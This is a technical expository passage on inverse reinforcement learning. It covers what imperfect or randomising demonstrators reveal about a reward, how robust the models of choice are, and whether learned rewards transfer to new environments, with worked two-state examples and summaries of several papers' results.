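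The number of runs needed for the first estimate doesn't depend on the number of states. If each run has ten steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1, about 3,500 runs are enough to estimate the return to within 0.25 with 97.5% probability. The second estimate requires more runs. In an ordinary finite MDP, the number of exploratory runs needed to score any reward grows quadratically with the number of states. In a linear MDP, where transitions and rewards are linear in d known features, it grows with d² and doesn't depend on the number of states.

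If both estimates are accurate enough to keep the estimated score within some tolerance of the true score, the algorithm can misclassify only rewards whose true score is within that tolerance of the threshold. The sample bounds are the same for optimal and imperfect demonstrators. This makes the framework usable in large problems where learning the feasible set is hopeless. However, with a positive threshold, the algorithm also accepts rewards under which the demonstrator is suboptimal. Planning with such a reward can give a poor result, as with v = 0.504 in the two-state example.

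With recorded data only, even unlimited demonstrations may not determine the score. Suppose the expert always takes one action at the start, and nobody has recorded where the other action leads. If it leads to a state with reward 1 instead of 0, the expert's regret is 1, and otherwise it is 0. In such cases, Lazzati and colleagues report the best and worst scores consistent with the data.

### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

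An imperfect demonstrator can add to what an optimal one reveals. Suppose an optimal demonstrator follows "stay in 1, go from 2", so that v ≤ 1/2 when u = 1. A second demonstrator stays in both states and has a regret of at most 0.1. Its regret is 1/4 − v/2, so v must be at least 0.3. Together they narrow v to between 0.3 and 0.5, whereas the optimal demonstrator alone sets no lower limit. The 2024 work on sub-optimal experts studies this combination.

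Kim and colleagues ask whether imperfect demonstrators are enough on their own. For each demonstrator k, with occupancy measure d_k, someone declares an upper bound ε_k on the regret. The method keeps the rewards that satisfy all the bounds at once. This joint feasible set has a description by linear inequalities: the dual linear program's constraints on V, plus one inequality per demonstrator,

(1−γ) Σₛ μ(s) V(s) − r · d_k ≤ ε_k

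Let the true reward again have u = 1 and v = 0, and suppose that neither demonstrator is optimal. One stays in both states, with a regret of 1/4, and the other goes from both, earning nothing, with a regret of 3/4. If the declared bounds are exactly right and u = 1, they give:

| Demonstrator | Declared bound | Accepted values of v |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in both | 1/4 | 0 to 3 |
| Go from both | 3/4 | 1/2 or less |
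| Both together | | 0 to 1/2 |

The policy "stay in 1, go from 2" is optimal for every reward in the joint set, although nobody demonstrated it. The second demonstrator earns nothing, so their regret equals the optimal return. This rules out large values of v, which would raise the optimal return above 3/4 and so put the regret above the bound.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of rewards. Kim and colleagues show that it shrinks the set exactly when the declared bound is below the new demonstrator's largest regret under any reward still in the set. In the example, "stay in both" leaves v between 0 and 3. The largest regret of the second demonstrator, "go from both", over this range is 9/4, so adding it shrinks the set if the declared bound is below 9/4.

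The paper also gives a condition that is easier to check. Let α be the share of time that the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs no earlier demonstrator used, and let n be the number of pairs the earlier ones used. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's declared bound is below α/n. This is because, under the reward that equals 1/n on each of the n pairs and 0 elsewhere, all the earlier demonstrators are optimal but the new one has a regret of α/n. The condition is very strict in large problems. If earlier demonstrators used 400 pairs, the declared bound must be below 0.0025 even when the new demonstrator uses none of them.

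Kim and colleagues measure how far the joint set is from the right one by the largest regret that the true optimal policy, with occupancy d*, has under any reward in the joint set. They prove two upper bounds on this regret, both assuming that the declared levels don't exclude the rewards they want to recover.

The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal. If the mixture's occupancy is d and the average declared level, with the same weights, is ε, then

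mismatch ≤ (total absolute difference between d and d*) + ε

The proof uses the linearity of return. The mixture's regret is at most ε, and replacing d by d* changes the return by at most the total absolute difference between them, because every reward entry has absolute value at most 1. For the single demonstrator with the 1% slip and ε = 0.002, the bound is 0.007. The actual mismatch is 0.002, at v = 0.504.

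The second bound doesn't require anyone to be close to optimal. It says that the mismatch is at most δ if the demonstrators can expose every reward r̃ under which d* has a regret above δ. To expose r̃, there must be a demonstrator k and a reference reward r′, for which d* is optimal, such that

- k's regret under r′ is at most ε_k and within δ of it, and
- changing the reward from r′ to r̃ raises the return of d* by more than it raises k's.

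Then k's regret under r̃ is the sum of three terms: the regret of d* under r̃, which exceeds δ; the difference in how much the two returns rise, which is positive; and k's regret under r′, which is at least ε_k − δ. The sum exceeds ε_k, so the joint set excludes r̃.

This result requires tight declared bounds as well as sufficient coverage, although the abstract lists coverage as the only requirement. A demonstrator whose declared bound is much larger than any plausible regret doesn't narrow the set of possible rewards. If both bounds in the two-demonstrator example are 0.05 too large, the joint set grows from 0 ≤ v ≤ 0.5 to −0.1 ≤ v ≤ 0.6 and again includes rewards for which "stay in both" is the unique optimum.

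### Where pooled estimators fail

Many existing methods fit one reward to all the demonstrations. Maximum-entropy estimators assume that each demonstrator chooses better actions more often, with a noise level that depends on skill. Ranking estimators fit a reward to statements that one demonstration is better than another. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which the error of each type of estimator stays constant even as the first bound on the feasible set's mismatch is made arbitrarily small.

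The maximum entropy case has one state and two actions. One good demonstrator nearly always picks the better action, and many bad ones always pick the worse. The bad demonstrators' declared bound of 1 doesn't rule out any rewards, so the joint set depends only on the good demonstrator. But the maximum entropy estimator counts every bad choice as weak evidence that the worse action is better, and enough bad choices outweigh the good demonstrator.

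The number of bad demonstrators needed to mislead the estimator depends on the noise levels it assumes. To make the worse action look better by 0.5, the construction needs only two if the estimator assumes that all demonstrators are equally reliable. It needs 204 if the estimator assumes a reward sensitivity of 10 for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for the bad ones. A sensible choice of noise levels can therefore greatly increase the number needed, but it doesn't rule out the failure.

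The ranking case is less convincing. It has one good demonstrator, two identical mediocre ones and one bad one, and the three types mostly pick different actions. The estimator receives only the comparisons that rank each of the others above the bad demonstrator. It puts all the reward on the mediocre pair's action because that action appears in two comparisons instead of one. Adding the two comparisons that rank the good demonstrator above the mediocre ones moves all the reward to the best action. The feasible-set method, meanwhile, receives a declared level of zero for the good demonstrator, which already implies that the best action is optimal.

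### The experiments

Kim and colleagues test their method on a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each of which carries the decision maker from its entrance to another cell. In one setting, the first demonstrator knows how to use one portal, the second knows two, and so on up to 20. In the other, each demonstrator knows a single different portal. Every demonstrator provides 100 runs of 40 steps. The score is the regret of the true optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

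| Demonstrators | Method | Score with 1 | Score with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Joint feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Joint feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most interesting because no demonstrator in them is close to optimal. The joint feasible set combines what each demonstrator knows, while maximum entropy barely improves.

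However, a constant reward would also get a perfect score of 0, because every policy is optimal for it. So a low score shows that the learned reward doesn't penalise the optimal policy, but not that planning with the reward would find that policy. To avoid uninformative rewards, the method picks the reward in the joint set that maximises the difference between the demonstrators' average return and that of a baseline policy assumed to be much worse. The maximum-entropy method doesn't use this baseline, and the experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from using it.

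The second experiment uses Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The 2,000 training tasks are arithmetic questions that each take one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators can use one tool and writes a placeholder for the others. Kim and colleagues then test how often the learned scores rank a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool.

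The joint feasible set's success rate rises from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy averages 32.3%, worse than a coin toss. The baseline in this experiment is an answer containing only placeholders, so comparing the demonstrators with it highlights the calls they got right. This favours the joint feasible set, because most demonstrators write a placeholder on any given call, and under maximum entropy those count as evidence that the placeholder is correct.

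### Are the declared levels right?

The guarantees depend on declared regret levels that nobody can infer from the demonstrations alone, because a demonstrator's regret depends on the true reward, which the learner is trying to find. Some applications may have outside evidence, such as exam results or the known cost of an error, but it would have to be on the same scale as the reward.

Overstating a regret level makes the reward set larger than necessary, while understating it can exclude the true reward without warning. In the two-demonstrator example, declaring a regret of 0.2 for "stay in both" when it is really 0.25 changes the joint set to 0.1 ≤ v ≤ 0.5. This set looks more precise but no longer contains v = 0. The learner would still choose the right policy here, though in other cases it might not. A level of 0.7 for "go from both" leaves no reward with u = 1, which at least makes the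 mistake detectable. With Kim and colleagues' normalisation, the set can never be empty, because the constant reward satisfies every constraint.

If the levels are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. Validation helps only if the learner has an independent measure of good behaviour, in which case it has less need to infer the reward from demonstrations. Both experiments use a level of 0.1 for every demonstrator, including those in the grid who know one portal and the one who knows all 20. The experiments therefore don't test how much declaring the wrong level would hurt.

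*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids declared levels by choosing the reward that minimises the sum of several experts' regrets. This would not work with exact return maximisation, since the zero reward brings the sum to zero. Regularisation prevents this. For example, if the objective also rewards randomness, a zero reward makes purely random behaviour optimal, so experts who act less randomly have positive regret under it.

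## Does a demonstrator who randomises reveal more about the reward?

A demonstrator who randomises reveals more about the reward than an exactly optimal one if the action probabilities depend on how much reward each action loses. When mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, the learner can infer how much reward a mistake loses from how often it occurs. The feasible reward set then shrinks from a cone to a flat set in which only the shaping part is free. But the learner must know how the demonstrator's choices depend on the reward, and it can't learn this from the demonstrations.

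### An entropy bonus moves the optimum off the vertices

An entropy-regularised policy maximises return plus β times the entropy of its action choices. The entropy in state s is

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s),

which is 0 for a certain choice and log |A| for a uniform one. The problem is now to maximise

r · d + β Σₛ d(s) H(s)

over the occupancy polytope. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that such a bonus makes the objective strictly concave in the occupancy measure. Every reward therefore has exactly one optimal occupancy measure, including rewards for which several vertices used to tie.

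The entropy-regularised optimum uses every action. Suppose a policy never takes some action in a state it visits. Shifting a small probability p to that action lowers the return by at most a fixed multiple of p, but raises the entropy by about p log(1/p). Since log(1/p) grows without limit as p shrinks, the entropy gain exceeds the loss in return for small enough p, so the original policy was not optimal. The optimal occupancy measure therefore has no zero entries and lies in the interior of the polytope.

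The optimal probabilities have an explicit form. Let V(s) be the best achievable value from state s, now counting future entropy bonuses, and let Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Choosing probabilities to maximise Σₐ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − β log π(a | s)] gives

π(a | s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)] / β), with V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a) / β)

These formulas are smooth in the reward, so the policy no longer jumps at a boundary. The change can still be steep. In the two-state example with u = 1 and β = 0.01, the probability of staying in state 2 rises from near 0 to near 1 over a few hundredths of v:

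| v | Unregularised | Entropy-regularised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.52 | 1 | 0.98 |

At the tie the probability is 0.62 rather than one half, because staying in state 2 lets the decision maker randomise there again and collect another bonus. In state 1 the choice is almost certain, so it earns little bonus.

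Randomising reduces the return only slightly when β is small. The regularised policy's return plus bonus is at least as high as the best deterministic policy's, and the bonus is at most β log |A|, so its regret is at most β log |A|. With two actions and β = 0.01, this bound is about 0.007.

### From a cone to a flat set

Taking logarithms of the policy formula and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

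The last two terms are the shaping vector F_V, so every reward that produces π is β log π plus shaping. Cao and colleagues prove the converse, that for any function V this equation defines a reward whose regularised optimal policy is π and whose value function is V. When this reward is substituted into the formula for the value, the sum over actions becomes exp(V(s)/β) times the sum of the probabilities, which is 1, so V satisfies the formula.

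Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 50 states and 4 actions, the reward has 200 entries. The policy supplies 150 independent probabilities, because the four in each state must sum to 1, so 50 dimensions of the reward remain undetermined. A deterministic policy leaves a cone of possible rewards with all 200 dimensions.

Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example stays on 90% of visits to state 1 and on 20% of visits to state 2. Converting β log π to the (u, v) plane gives a single point:

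u = β log 4.5 ≈ 1.50β and v = −β log 2 ≈ −0.69β

Observing the deterministic policy that this demonstrator roughly follows, "stay in 1, go from 2", would narrow the reward only to the sector u ≥ 0, v ≤ u/2. If the learner doesn't know β, the point becomes a ray from the origin, because multiplying the reward and β by the same number leaves the behaviour unchanged.

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator applies the same exponential formula to the ordinary optimal values, which exclude future entropy bonuses. β log π then equals the advantage over an optimal policy, up to a constant in each state, so the reward is again determined up to shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove this for both kinds of demonstrator.

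The zero reward no longer fits every behaviour, and because the demonstrator tries every action, enough data will now cover every state that any policy can reach. The learned reward also ranks all policies correctly in the same environment, as Skalse and Abate note, whereas the optimal actions alone almost never determine a full ranking.

### Other regularisers and active constraints

Entropy is one of many possible regularisers. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour let the decision maker maximise r · d − f(d) for any convex function f, possibly with cost constraints. Their full theorem, for a differentiable f, is that d is optimal exactly when

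r = ∇f(d) + F_η + Σᵢ ξᵢ cᵢ − Σₛ,ₐ λ(s, a) e(s, a)

Here ∇f is the gradient of f, the cᵢ are the cost vectors of the active constraints (those that hold with equality), and the multipliers ξᵢ and λ(s, a) are nonnegative. As before, λ(s, a) can be positive only where d(s, a) = 0. Setting f = 0 recovers the normal cone. With an entropy bonus, ∇f(d) is β log π and no entry of d is zero, so if no constraints are active, the policy determines the reward up to shaping.

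Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate the difference with one state, two actions and the reward (0, 2). Under entropy regularisation with β = 1, the optimal probabilities are about (0.12, 0.88). The log odds of the second action are 2, so the learner recovers the gap between the rewards exactly. Only a constant added to both rewards remains unknown.

With the penalty ‖d‖²/2, half the sum of the squared probabilities, in place of the entropy bonus, the best probability for the second action is (1 + g)/2, where g is the reward gap in its favour, as long as g is at most 1. For larger gaps it is 1. The reward (0, 2) therefore gives the policy (0, 1), which is optimal for every gap of 1 or more. The rewards compatible with this policy again form a cone, but its tip is at a gap of 1 instead of 0.

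If the gradient of f becomes infinite at the boundary of the polytope, the optimum always stays inside. Entropy has this property, as does relative entropy, which penalises moving away from a reference policy. The squared norm lacks it, as does sparse Tsallis entropy, a regulariser that lets a policy drop poor actions altogether.

A safety constraint can restore the cone even with an entropy bonus. In the same one-state problem, suppose the second action may have probability at most 3/4. Its probability would be 0.88 without the limit, so the constraint is active and the demonstrator's policy is (1/4, 3/4). The true gap is 2, but a learner who overlooks the limit infers a gap of log 3 ≈ 1.10. If the learner knows about the limit, they can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.10, because raising the second reward further would not change the behaviour. This information is lost only when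 the constraint is active. Had the true gap been 1, the demonstrator would have chosen the second action 73% of the time, and the learner could have recovered the gap exactly.

### Nearly deterministic demonstrators

In theory, the demonstrator's choice probabilities identify the reward up to shaping for any positive β, however small. In practice, the learner has to estimate these probabilities from a finite number of choices, which is harder when a skilled demonstrator makes very few mistakes.

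With one state, two actions and β = 0.01, the odds of a demonstrator choosing the worse action are exp(−10), or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, if the better action is worth 0.1 more. If it is worth 0.2 more, they are exp(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A learner needs roughly 66,000 choices for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake in the first case, and until a mistake appears, the two demonstrators look the same. Telling a gap of 0.2 from one of 0.3 would take about 1.5 billion choices.

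A demonstrator can also be too random. With n independent choices, a known β and a probability p of the worse action, the standard error of the estimated gap is approximately β / √(n p (1−p)). For a true gap of 0.1 and 1,000 choices:

| β | Chance of the worse action | Standard error, as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 63% |
| 0.04 | 7.6% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 0.0045% | no estimate in 96% of samples, which contain no mistake |

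The demonstrator who reveals the most about the reward picks the worse action about 8% of the time. In a larger problem, no single β produces that rate in every state, because the gaps between actions differ from state to state. The learner will estimate small advantages well but learn little about large ones except that they are large.

The guarantees of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also weaken as β falls. For rewards built from a bounded combination of features, they give a number of demonstrated runs that is enough for the learned policy to be close to the expert's. Suppose there are ten features of size at most 1, and we want, with 95% probability, the absolute differences in action probabilities to sum to at most 0.1 on average over the states the expert visits. Their formula gives about 8 million runs for β = 1 and about 77 billion for β = 0.01. These numbers may be far larger than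 necessary, but for a fixed accuracy they grow as 1/β².

Errors from other sources easily outnumber such rare mistakes. If 1% of the log entries are wrong, a learner who assumes β = 0.01 infers a gap of 0.01 × log 99 ≈ 0.046, whether the true gap is 0.1 or 0.2.

### Identification comes from the model of choice

The 1% logging error shows that the extra information depends on an assumed formula as well as on randomness. The learner uses this formula to infer the size of a reward difference from the frequencies, and a different formula gives a different reward.

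Suppose the demonstrator in the two-state example intends to follow "stay in 1, go from 2" but slips on 10% of visits to either state, regardless of how much reward a slip loses. Both the entropy model and the Boltzmann model then infer u ≈ 1.46β and v ≈ −1.46β, which is the direction of the centroid reward from earlier. The slips carry no information about the reward, so both models give this same precise estimate for every true reward in the sector.

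The two standard models can also imply different optimal policies. Suppose the demonstrator stays on 90% of visits to state 1 and 55% of visits to state 2. Under the Boltzmann model the more frequent action is always the better one, so staying is optimal in both states. The entropy model gives u ≈ 1.70β and v ≈ 0.70β, which lies below the line v = u/2, so the best action in state 2 is to go. In this model, the entropy bonus that the demonstrator can collect again in state 2 accounts for part of the staying. The observed frequencies are equally consistent with both models. If the entropy model is right, the policy planned with the Boltzmann reward falls about 0.07β short of the optimum.

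An extreme case is a demonstrator who tries to minimise return. Someone who minimises return under −r behaves the same as someone who maximises it under r, if both have the same liking for randomness. Learning the model of choice from the same demonstrations therefore can't distinguish the two without further assumptions. Skalse and Abate cite an analysis by Armstrong and Mindermann, who found that learning the reward and the model together always admits degenerate solutions, even with a preference for simple explanations.

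Skalse and colleagues make a related point about people who compare pairs of trajectories. If mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula, noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than perfect ones, because the error rate depends on the difference between the two returns. They warn that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data.

### Which errors can the model tolerate?

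Since no model of human choice is exactly right, Skalse and Abate ask which errors are harmless when a learner assumes one model and the demonstrator follows another. They call the assumed model robust to the error if, whatever the true reward, every reward the learner might return still leads to the right conclusions. Their strict standard requires the correct ranking of all policies, while a looser one requires only the correct optimal policies.

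| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the full ranking | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | A wrong β | Any demonstrator who sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often |
| Entropy-regularised | A wrong β | No simple description |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the learned reward. As the last column shows, the Boltzmann model tolerates a broad range of demonstrators, including the one with the fixed 10% slip rate. For that demonstrator, the learner gets the size of every advantage wrong but still finds the right optimal policy. The model doesn't tolerate entropy-regularised demonstrators, who may take a suboptimal action most often, as in the 55% example.

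Errors about the environment are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, however small the error, because both determine which vectors count as shaping. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.5 but the learner uses 0.51. The learner then treats its shaping vector for η = (1000, 0) as harmless and may add it to the reward. Under the true discount factor, this vector is a shaping vector plus a penalty of 10 for every step into state 1. For the demonstrator with u = 1.50 and v = −0.69, taking β = 1, the penalty changes the best policy from "stay in 1, go from 2" to "go from 1, stay in 2".

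This failure occurs only if the learner returns a reward with a very large shaping part, and limiting the size of η limits the damage in proportion. A learner of state-action rewards can avoid the problem by reporting β log π. The value function V is zero for that reward, so it reproduces π for every discount factor and every set of transition probabilities. In the demonstrator's own environment, it differs from the true reward only by shaping. Reporting this reward amounts to assuming that the demonstrator ignores later rewards, and Cao and colleagues observe that this assumption is implicit in many maximum-entropy methods. A learner who restricts the reward to depend only on the state or on a few features can't report β log π unless it happens to have that form.

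Small errors in the observed policy can matter too. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards after removing shaping and scale, and show that by this measure no continuous model of choice is robust to small changes in the policy. Suppose there is one state with two actions. Changing the probability of the first action from 51% to 49% turns a slight preference for it into a slight preference for the second. After scaling, the two inferred rewards are as far apart as rewards can be, although 1,000 observed choices would not reliably distinguish the two policies. Skalse and Abate note that their proof applies to rewards very close to zero, where the demonstrator barely cares what happens, so the result is a weaker objection to IRL than the one about the discount factor.

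Some empirical evidence supports improving the models. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues tested IRL with several biases from behavioural psychology and found that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models become more accurate.

### Zero gradients and smoothing

Randomised choice also solves a computational problem. Many learning methods adjust the reward by gradient descent. They plan with the current reward, measure the mismatch between the planned and demonstrated behaviour, and calculate how a small change in the reward would reduce it. With exact planning, the derivative of the optimal occupancy measure with respect to the reward is zero inside every cone and undefined on the boundaries. If the current estimate is u = v = 1 and the demonstrator goes from state 2, lowering v to 0.9 leaves the mismatch unchanged,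 so the gradient is zero even though v should fall below 1/2.

Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, treat this as a general problem of linear programs, which also affects ranking and shortest paths. One remedy is the entropy bonus. Theirs is to add random noise to the objective, solve the problem many times and average the solutions. For an MDP the smoothed occupancy measure is

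d_σ(r) = E[d*(r + σZ)]

where Z is a vector of random numbers, σ sets the noise level and d*(·) is the optimal vertex for the reward in brackets. In terms of the normal fan, d_σ is an average of the vertices in which each has a weight equal to the probability that the noisy reward lands in its cone. These probabilities vary smoothly with r. If the entries of Z are independent standard normal draws, the derivatives are also simple averages:

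∂d_σ(s, a) / ∂r(s′, a′) = E[d*(r + σZ)(s, a) · Z(s′, a′)] / σ

The method needs only an ordinary solver, and the noisy problems can run in parallel.

When u = 1, v = 0.4 and σ = 0.1, with noise on all four rewards, the noisy reward falls in the cone of "stay in both" with probability 0.21 and otherwise almost always in the cone of "stay in 1, go from 2". The smoothed occupancy of "2 stay" is therefore about 0.10, whereas exact planning gives 0. Raising v by 0.01 increases this occupancy by about 0.012, so gradient descent has a nonzero gradient to follow.

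Averaging introduces bias. *PyEPO* (2022), a paper on a software library for such methods, explains that the average is a mixture of feasible solutions, not the optimal solution. In the example its return is 0.740, against 0.750 for the optimal policy. Berthet and colleagues prove that the loss is at most proportional to the noise level. This also follows from the earlier regret bound, because each noisy solution is optimal for a reward that differs from r by σZ. Reducing σ to 0.01 makes the bias negligible, but it also puts the boundary eight standard deviations away, so the useful gradient vanishes too.

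Berthet and colleagues show that smoothing by averaging over noise always has the same effect as subtracting some convex regulariser. With one state and Gumbel noise, which has a skewed bell-shaped distribution, the regulariser is exactly the entropy bonus with β = σ. The noise can also model a demonstrator who plans perfectly in each run but with a slightly wrong idea of the reward. Such a demonstrator's average occupancy measure determines the reward up to shaping, provided the learner knows the noise distribution.

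A learner who smooths its own planning doesn't gain this information when the demonstrator is deterministic. The smoothed occupancy measure never reaches a vertex, so the fit keeps improving as the learner scales up any reward from the interior of the demonstrator's cone. If the learner limits the reward's size to stop this, the limit and the noise distribution together determine which reward in the cone the learner returns.

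## Does a reward learned in one environment work in another?

Learning a reward is more useful than copying the demonstrator's behaviour when the environment may change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this the main motivation for IRL, since a reward describes the task separately from the transition probabilities. But the demonstrations narrow the reward only to a normal cone, or to a flat set if the demonstrator randomises, and both depend on the environment. Two rewards that fit the same demonstrations can therefore make different behaviour optimal in another environment.

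### How the cones move

Suppose that in the two-state example, going from state 2 succeeds only with probability q and otherwise leaves the decision maker in state 2. Staying in state 1 forever is worth V(1) = u/(1−γ), so a decision maker who keeps trying to leave state 2 has

V(2) = γ[qV(1) + (1−q)V(2)], which gives V(2) = γqu / [(1−γ)(1−γ(1−q))]

Staying in state 2 forever is worth v/(1−γ). The two are equal when

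v = γqu / (1−γ(1−q))

This boundary moves with both q and γ. Compare the rewards (u, v) = (1, 0.4) and (1, −5):

| γ | q | Boundary | Best action in state 2 for (1, 0.4) | Best action in state 2 for (1, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | v = u/2 | go | go |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | v = u/3 | stay | go |
| 0.3 | 1 | v = 0.3u | stay | go |

In the original environment, both rewards lie in the cone of rewards for which "stay in 1, go from 2" is optimal, so a learner who confuses them has zero regret. At q = 1/2, the regret depends on which reward is mistaken for the other. If the true reward is (1, 0.4) and the learner plans with (1, −5), the regret is only 1/30. If the true reward is (1, −5) and the learner plans with (1, 0.4), the learner stays in state 2 and gets a scaled return of −2 when 2/3 was available.

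These two rewards can still have the same optimal policy after a small change in the environment. With γ = 1/2, the boundary is v = qu/(1+q), so they have the same optimal policy whenever q is above 2/3. Other rewards in the cone lie closer to the boundary, so a smaller change in q puts them on the other side.

Changing the start distribution doesn't change the cone if the demonstrator visits every state, because the signs of the advantages don't depend on where runs begin.

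### Shaping is harmless in only one environment

The earlier example of a wrong discount factor showed that a shaping vector for one environment can change the best policy in another. The same can happen when the transition probabilities differ. Let the true reward be (1, 0, 0, 0), in the order 1 stay, 1 go, 2 stay, 2 go. A learner in the original environment might return this reward plus (2, 4, 0, −2), the shaping vector for η = (4, 0). The sum, (3, 4, 0, −2), ranks all policies correctly in that environment.

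At q = 1/2 the shaping vector for the same η is (2, 4, 0, −1), because an attempt to leave state 2 now reaches state 1 only half the time. Compared with this vector, the learned reward has an extra penalty of 1 for each attempt to leave state 2. Planning with the learned reward produces "stay in both", whose true return is 1/2, while leaving state 2 would give 2/3.

The size of η again limits the damage, and the earlier regret bound gives a figure for it. Going from transition probabilities P to P′ turns the old shaping vector into a new one plus an error of γ Σₛ′ [P′(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] η(s′). The regret is at most twice the largest entry of that error, so

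regret ≤ γ × (largest total change in any pair's next-state probabilities) × (max η − min η)

In the example the bound is ½ · 1 · 4 = 2, far above the actual 1/6.

Rewards that depend on the next state add another ambiguity. A reward of 1 for every attempt to leave state 2 is equivalent to a reward of 1 for every successful attempt when q = 1, but at q = 1/2 the second averages only 1/2 per attempt. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a result by Skalse and colleagues that knowing only such averages is not enough for transfer.

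### What transfer to every nearby environment requires

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that IRL generalises to a set of environments if all the rewards that fit the demonstrations have the same optimal occupancy measures in each of them. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The demonstrator maximises return minus a strictly convex regulariser, which the learner knows.
- The regulariser is differentiable, and its gradient becomes infinite at the boundary of the occupancy polytope, as with entropy.
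- The true reward belongs to the class of rewards that the learner considers.
- Some policy uses every state-action pair and satisfies every cost constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition).

IRL generalises to all transition probabilities in a neighbourhood of the original ones, and to all levels of the cost constraints, if and only if every reward that fits the demonstrations equals the true reward plus a constant. This holds for any neighbourhood, however small.

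One direction is immediate, because adding a constant to the reward never changes the optimal policy. For the other, we loosen the cost constraints until none binds. A reward that produces the right behaviour under some transition probabilities then differs from the true reward only by a shaping vector for those probabilities. So a reward that transfers to the whole neighbourhood must differ from the true reward by a vector that is a shaping vector for every set of transition probabilities in it. It remains to find two sets of transition probabilities in the neighbourhood whose only shared shaping vectors are the constants.

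The proof begins with two extreme environments. In the first, one action keeps the agent in its current state and another moves it to the next state in a fixed order. The second swaps these two actions. By direct calculation, the only shaping vectors the two environments share are the constant ones. Both environments may be far from the original, so the proof takes a small step from the original towards each. The two resulting environments share only the constant vectors whenever a certain determinant, which is a polynomial in the step size, is nonzero. This polynomial is nonzero at the full step, so it has finitely many roots, and arbitrarily small steps can avoid them.

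In the two-state example, q = 1 and q = 1/2 form such a pair. The entries for staying force η to be the same in both environments, and the entry for "2 go" then requires η(1) = η(2).

The space of shaping vectors has |S| dimensions, and the constants account for only one of them. So with more than one state and an unrestricted reward, IRL never generalises in this sense. But this standard counts even a tiny difference in the resulting policies as a failure. A learner who can tolerate some regret and keeps the shaping part small may still do well in a nearby environment.

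### Restricting the reward class

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the learner may be able to rule out shaping. Let the columns of Φ be the features, and let the columns of Ξ be the cost vectors together with one shaping vector per state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove, under the same assumptions, that the demonstrations determine the reward exactly if

rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ

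This means that no nonzero combination of features is also a combination of shaping and cost vectors. In the two-state example, suppose the learner knows that going has reward 0. The features are then "1 stay" and "2 stay". Φ and Ξ each have rank 2, and together they have rank 4, so the condition holds. With state-only rewards, the combined rank is 3 because both spans contain the constant vectors. The condition fails here even though an unknown constant would not prevent transfer, so it is sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

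The guarantee applies only if the features can represent the true reward, which they can't if going carries a penalty.

A test on a grid of 36 cells shows the difference a restriction can make. The demonstrator moves in the intended direction 90% of the time and otherwise ends up in a random neighbouring cell. Two cells pay 0.5 and the rest pay nothing. Two safety constraints each limit the share of time spent in a marked rectangle to 2%. The learner sees the demonstrator's exact occupancy measure and uses either 20 features, one per cell on the edge of the grid, or 36, one per cell. Only the smaller class satisfies the rank condition. The test then removes the limits:

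| Learner | Occupancy error with limits | Occupancy error without limits | Loss without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits, 20 features | 0.00000001 | 0.0000001 | below 10⁻¹² |
| Knows the limits, 36 features | 0.000002 | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the limits, 20 features | 0.095 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits, 36 features | 0.0093 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

The occupancy error is the total absolute difference from the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and the loss includes the entropy bonus.

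With 36 features, a cost vector is a possible reward, because it equals 1 on the marked cells and 0 elsewhere. Even a learner who knows the limits can't tell how rewarding those cells are. If the learner ignores the limits, it infers that the demonstrator avoids the cells because it dislikes them. This inference works fairly well while the limits hold, since the constrained optimum is also the unconstrained optimum for the demonstrator's reward minus a multiple of each cost vector. Once the limits are removed, the learner keeps avoiding cells that the demonstrator would now enter.

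The test changes only the constraint levels. It supports the theory about safety limits but provides no evidence on transfer to new transition probabilities.

### Several environments with an optimal demonstrator

If the learner can watch the same demonstrator in several environments, each one supplies its own cone, and the true reward lies in all of them. Suppose the demonstrator leaves state 2 when γ = 0.5 but stays there when γ = 0.3, with q = 1 and staying in state 1 both times. The first observation gives v ≤ 0.5u and the second gives v ≥ 0.3u, so

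0.3u ≤ v ≤ 0.5u

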